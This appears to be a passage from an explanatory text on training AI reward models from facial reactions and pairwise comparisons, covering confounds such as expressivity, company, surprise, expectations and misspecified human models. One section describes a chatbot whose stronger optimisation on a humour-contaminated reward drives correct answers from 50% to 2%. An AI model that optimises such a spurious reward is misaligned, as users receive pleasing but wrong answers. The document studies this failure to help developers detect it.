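Neither training on comparisons nor training on scores is always right. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises applicants to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out, which is slightly more convenient for the majority and very harmful to the students who need the money. Training on scores could prevent this, but it gives the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences or, when the scores come from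 faces, the most extreme expressions.

The two methods agree if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. Otherwise, even unlimited comparisons may not show which answer has the highest average value. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally large groups of readers, who value summaries of different lengths as follows.

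| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Training on comparisons ranks the medium summary first, although no group strongly wants it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures such losses with a ratio called the *distortion*, which is the best achievable average value divided by the average value that training achieves. The distortion here would be 1.33 if the system always wrote medium summaries.

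According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), comparisons leave out information such as how intensely people prefer one answer to another. People who care more tend to smile more, but the size of a smile also depends on how expressive the person is. To separate strength of preference from expressiveness, the developer needs each person's reactions to something whose value is known, such as small cash prizes. If the lively woman's score rises by 3 points when she wins ten cents, her 3 points about insulin don't show that she cares unusually strongly.

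### More data, more confidence in the wrong answer

Some people smile when they are frustrated, as most of the students did at the broken web form. Suppose Eve, the invented viewer who tends to smile at bad answers, prefers short answers. The decoder assumes that each of her visible reactions has a 60% chance of pointing to the answer she likes better, but for her the true chance is 40%. The table shows what the developer would conclude if exactly 40% of her reactions pointed to the answer she likes better.

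| Visible reactions | Favouring long answers | Favouring short answers | Estimated probability that Eve prefers long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 69% |
| 30 | 18 | 12 | 92% |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 99.97% |

After ten reactions the model leans slightly toward the wrong conclusion, and after a hundred it is almost certain of it. Its confidence grows just as it would for a user who smiles at good answers, so the developer gets no warning. Adding reactions from other people makes the error worse if most of them smile when pleased, because this strengthens the model's assumption that Eve does too.

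Only Eve's own ratings would reveal the problem. With reactions this weak, she would need to rate about 65 answers she had also reacted to before the developer could be 95% sure, even if her ratings were perfect. Obvious failures, such as a reply in the wrong language, might cause clearer reactions, so she would need to rate fewer answers.

The order of movements may also give a clue. Gratch, Cheng and colleagues (2013), in *Felt emotion and social context determine the intensity of smiles*, describe a woman who, just after bad luck in a game against a stranger, briefly tightened and pressed her lips together, then smiled. A decoder that recorded only her strongest smile would miss the lip movement before it. This is a single case, and the researchers did not test how often this sequence occurs.

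### Company mistaken for quality

Students in Fridlund's study smiled more beside a friend without reporting significantly more happiness. This causes a systematic error when smiles are used to compare products that people use mostly in company with products they use mostly alone. Suppose people smile after 30% of the answers they read with others and 10% of those they read alone, regardless of quality. If a family reads 80% of a recipe assistant's answers together, but a parent has company for only 20% of a tax assistant's answers, the recipes get smiles 26% of the time and the tax answers 14%. The recipe assistant then looks almost twice as good.

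Gratch and colleagues measured how much the setting affects smiling when people's feelings are about the same. In their experiment, 136 people played a video game against a friend or a stranger, whom they could see on live video. The players took turns spinning a roulette wheel, which moved a mouse icon towards one player's goal. The researchers had secretly scripted the results. Software scored each player's smile from 0 to 100 during the two seconds after a spin.

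| Position in the game | Average smile with a friend | Average smile with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 66 | 33 |
| Ahead | 43 | 16 |
| Behind | 30 | 29 |
| Lost | 36 | 23 |

Friends and strangers reported nearly the same joy, and winners felt much more joy than losers. Yet people who lost to a friend smiled about as much as people who beat a stranger. Friends' smiles depended on how the game went, while strangers' smiles were mostly unrelated to it. Because how much a smile revealed depended on whether people played a friend or a stranger, subtracting a fixed amount for company wouldn't correct the error.

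A developer can look for this error by recording whether anyone else is present and comparing answers only within the same setting. A camera can count the faces in view, though it would miss someone listening on a call. The developer can also choose at random between two candidate answers to each question. Over time, people would see both answers in the same mix of settings, so the presence of others couldn't make one look better than the other. It could still bias comparisons between topics, for example by making answers about recipes look better than tax advice if people ask about recipes in company more often.

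### Surprise mistaken for value

People may also smile because something was unexpected. Lei and Gratch reported this in *Smiles Signal Surprise in a Social Dilemma* (2019), which studied a prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate or betray the other. In *Emotion or expressivity?*, Lei, Stefanov and Gratch used the same recordings of 716 people playing ten rounds for lottery tickets. If both players split, they got five tickets each, and if both stole, they got one each. If only one stole, that player got ten and the other got none.

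The researchers treated an outcome as more unexpected the more rarely it followed the previous round's outcome. Smile intensity correlated .53 with unexpectedness but didn't correlate with whether the outcome was good or bad for the player. A broader measure of how strongly people seemed to react, which software learned from observers' ratings, correlated .76 with unexpectedness, and .77 when it used only the face.

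A reward model that treated these smiles as approval would learn to produce surprises, whether or not anyone liked them. But the players were watching each other on video, so some smiles may have been meant for an opponent who had just stolen the tickets. The correlations also seem to compare kinds of outcome, so a single smile is probably a much weaker sign of surprise than .53 suggests. Surprise may also matter less in other games. Gratch and colleagues checked whether winning felt different to people who had earlier been behind, and found no sign of a difference in their smiles or reported joy.

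A decoder can't solve this by filtering out surprised faces, because most surprised people don't show surprise on their faces, even when they find a green room where they expected a corridor.

Feelings can depend on expectations. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* summarises gambling research by Rutledge and colleagues, in which people's reported happiness rose when a reward was better than expected and fell when it was worse. Even a perfect reading of someone's momentary happiness would then measure the difference between what they got and what they expected.

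People who deliberately train a machine also respond to such differences. In an experiment described in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, online workers taught a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square without stepping on green ones. The researchers told them that the dog was already bad, alright or good at this, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but indirect route. The workers rated each step on a scale from −50, a mild electric shock, to 50, praise and treats. The average rating for the first step of this route was 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

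The paper proposes that such feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the expected long-term value of taking action a in situation s, and V is the value of the learner's usual behaviour there. If an assistant whose answers are usually worth 3 gives one worth 5, the user's reaction is +2. If a better assistant, whose answers are usually worth 8, gives one worth 6, the reaction is −2. A reward model trained on both reactions would rank the answer worth 5 above the answer worth 6.

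This feedback is still useful for improving the assistant that produced the answer. The paper's algorithm, COACH, uses each reaction to make the current behaviour more or less likely, which requires only a signal of whether the action was better or worse than usual. The error appears when a developer stores reactions to several versions of an assistant and treats them all as scores on one scale.

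A developer could test whether reactions depend on expectations by showing the same answer to some users after a run of poor answers and to others after a run of good ones. If the first group reacts more positively, expectations matter, and the developer should record which version of the assistant each user was accustomed to. The test would not detect the kind of surprise found in the prisoner's dilemma, where people smiled at good and bad outcomes alike. To detect that, the developer needs both good and bad surprising answers.

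People also react to what they might have had. In *Disappointment and regret enhance corrugator reactivity in a gambling task*, Wu and Clark (2014) showed gamblers what they had won or lost, and then what the other option would have given them. The frowning muscle became more active after larger losses and when the gamblers saw that they had missed a larger gain. The smiling muscle didn't respond to either, although its activity did track how pleasant the same people found a set of pictures. A user who reads a mediocre answer and then an excellent one could frown at the second because getting it first would have saved her an hour. A system that matched the frown to the answer on the screen would record disapproval of the excellent answer.

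### Reactions to something else

A system may mistake a smile at a phone message for a reaction to the chatbot's answer. If such smiles happen at random times, these errors are random, and a developer can estimate how many to expect. Suppose a user reads 20 answers in an hour and the system counts any smile in the five seconds after each one. Those periods total 100 seconds, or about 3% of the hour. If she smiles at her phone 36 times in that hour, about one of those smiles will be counted by chance.

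But she may pick up the phone because the chatbot is slow. If she reads messages whenever a long answer is slow to appear, her reactions to her friends' jokes will be counted as rewards for long answers, and more data will strengthen the association.

Gaze tracking would show that she was looking away. A developer could also delay some answers by a random few seconds and check whether the smiles come later too. Encouragingly, in two of the games Lei and colleagues recorded, players' faces and bodies were most expressive just after the screen revealed a round's outcome, and especially inexpressive while they filled in a questionnaire. Reactions to real answers are harder to time, because the sentence that causes the reaction could be anywhere in the text.

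Timing can't distinguish amusement from approval, since both follow the same answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the resulting reward as a mixture:

reward = α × acceptability + (1 − α) × spurious feature

The developer wants acceptable answers, and α is the share of the reward that depends on acceptability. Training favours answers in proportion to exp(reward/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Suppose a chatbot gives a dull, correct answer half the time and a funny, wrong one the other half. The correct answer scores 1 for acceptability and 0 for humour, and the wrong one scores the reverse. If α is .4 and humour makes up the rest of the reward, the correct answer earns .4 and the wrong one .6.

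| Strength of optimisation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 50% |
| λ = 0.1 | 12% |
| λ = 0.05 | 2% |

Stronger optimisation makes the outcome worse, even if the reward model predicts users' smiles perfectly. The paper gives an example of a reward that looks predictive in training but lowers the share of acceptable answers. The same could happen with humour if most of the funny answers in the original data were also correct.

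The clearest way to check whether feedback mixes different standards is to ask some users both whether the answer amused them and whether it was right, preferably after they have had time to use it. Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a way to detect such mixing when nobody recorded which standard people used. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. From these ranges they calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers explain.

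They tested this on comparisons in which people had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. For one version of the model, r² was .89 with the helpfulness data and .77 with the harmlessness data, but only .53 with both together. A developer who saw a similar drop after adding facial reactions to ratings would have reason to suspect that the two measure different things. The drop wouldn't show why they differ, because the presence of other people, differences in expressivity and real disagreement could all cause it.

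### How wrong the model of the person can be

All of these errors come from a wrong assumption about how people react. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first show that when a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small difference between the assumed and actual behaviour can produce a very large error in the reward that a machine infers. However, the proof depends on changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, and real people are unlikely to differ from the assumption in that way.

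Their second result sets a limit on the error under a condition called strong log-concavity:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × difference between the assumed and actual behaviour

The condition requires, roughly, that once an action becomes less likely as its reward parameter rises, it can't become more likely again as the parameter rises further. The constant c measures how strongly this condition holds. When it holds, a better model of people guarantees a smaller maximum error in the reward. In simulated grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model of the person did not cause large errors in the reward.

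These results concern people's actions, but the condition is also a useful test for faces. Someone whose cheek muscle tightens at both very good and very bad answers would violate it, because their smiling first falls and then rises as the answers improve. Eve might satisfy it, since she smiles less as answers get better. But the guarantee wouldn't help much in her case, because a model that predicts she will smile at good answers is so wrong about her behaviour that the limit still allows a large error.

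*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that using the wrong model of a person does far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person walks towards a small reward because the larger one is too far away to notice. A machine that assumes the person can see both concludes that the small reward is nearly as valuable. By the same reasoning, a user who always smiles at bad answers could be as informative as anyone else if the developer knew about the habit.

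Developers can also misjudge how reliable a reaction is. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied β, which measures how closely a person's choices follow the reward. In their simulations, setting β too high did much more harm than setting it too low, because a high β implies that mistakes are almost impossible. Suppose two answers differ in value by 1 and a user smiles at the worse one. The smile multiplies the odds in favour of the worse answer by 1.5 if β is set to 0.41, and by 20 if it is set to 3. A developer who is unsure how much a smile reveals should therefore assume that it reveals little.

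Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from simulated people's responses to tasks with known rewards, using five responses for each of four reward functions. When the errors were random, this worked nearly as well as knowing β in advance. It also helped with some systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, but not with optimism, where people overestimate the chance of good outcomes. In a test with seven real people, estimating β improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference to learning from comparisons, which people found easy.

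The method considers only β values of zero or more. For Eve, the best fit would be zero, so the system would ignore her smiles. Allowing negative values would let the system use her smiles, but a few unlucky responses during calibration could then make it read a normal person's smiles as disapproval.

### What disagreement means

When smiles favour answer A half the time and answer B the other half, the readers may have no stable preference, may be divided into two camps, or may not care. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no number of anonymous choices between two options can distinguish these cases. A developer needs to distinguish them because the right response is to average if the variation is random, personalise answers if there are two camps, and ask a better question or leave the matter alone if readers are indifferent.

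To separate them, researchers can both let people say that they have no preference and ask the same person twice. If different people disagree in 50% of pairs and individuals contradict themselves in only 10%, most of the disagreement is lasting. Doubling the difference between the two percentages gives a score for lasting disagreement, here .8, where 0 means none and 1 means two equally large camps whose members never change their answers. In simulations designed to match the theory, only both measurements together reliably identified all three cases. Shirali and colleagues similarly found that pairing each comparison with another from the same person allows a partial correction, even without knowing who the person is.

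A facial decoder that must choose between A and B hides indifference in the same way, so it should be able to report no preference when a face is still. Repetition is less reliable with faces than with ratings, because a momentary reaction would look like a lasting preference if a reader smiled at the same joke twice. And if Ana smiles at good answers while Eve smiles at bad ones, their expressions will differ every time even though their opinions are identical. The developer would wrongly conclude that their preferences differ and start personalising. The developer still needs some ratings to tell differences of opinion from differences of expression.

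### Why coarse rankings can survive

A ranking stays correct if the systematic error for each item is smaller than half the smallest gap between items. In the taxi experiment, the smallest gap was $4, between hitting a roadblock and hitting a parked car. If the decoder scored reactions in dollars, it could misjudge every kind of event by $1.90 and still rank them correctly. Two of an assistant's answers might be worth 7.0 and 7.3 on a ten-point scale, and an error of 0.2 in each could reverse their order.

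Large differences in outcome sometimes show on the face despite other influences on it. Hofree and colleagues had an android announce the results of a game with its facial expressions, and found that people smiled more after winning. Their frowning muscles relaxed during each trial, but less when they had lost. A developer could reasonably use such reactions to detect that a robot has dropped a cup, even if they are useless for choosing between two polite ways of apologising.

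A wide gap between two outcomes protects their ranking only from errors that are small compared with the gap. Strangers in the roulette game smiled less when they were ahead than when they were behind, even though being ahead gave players more joy. If a person's smiles mean the opposite of what the decoder assumes, the decoder will rank even a car crash above a rescue.
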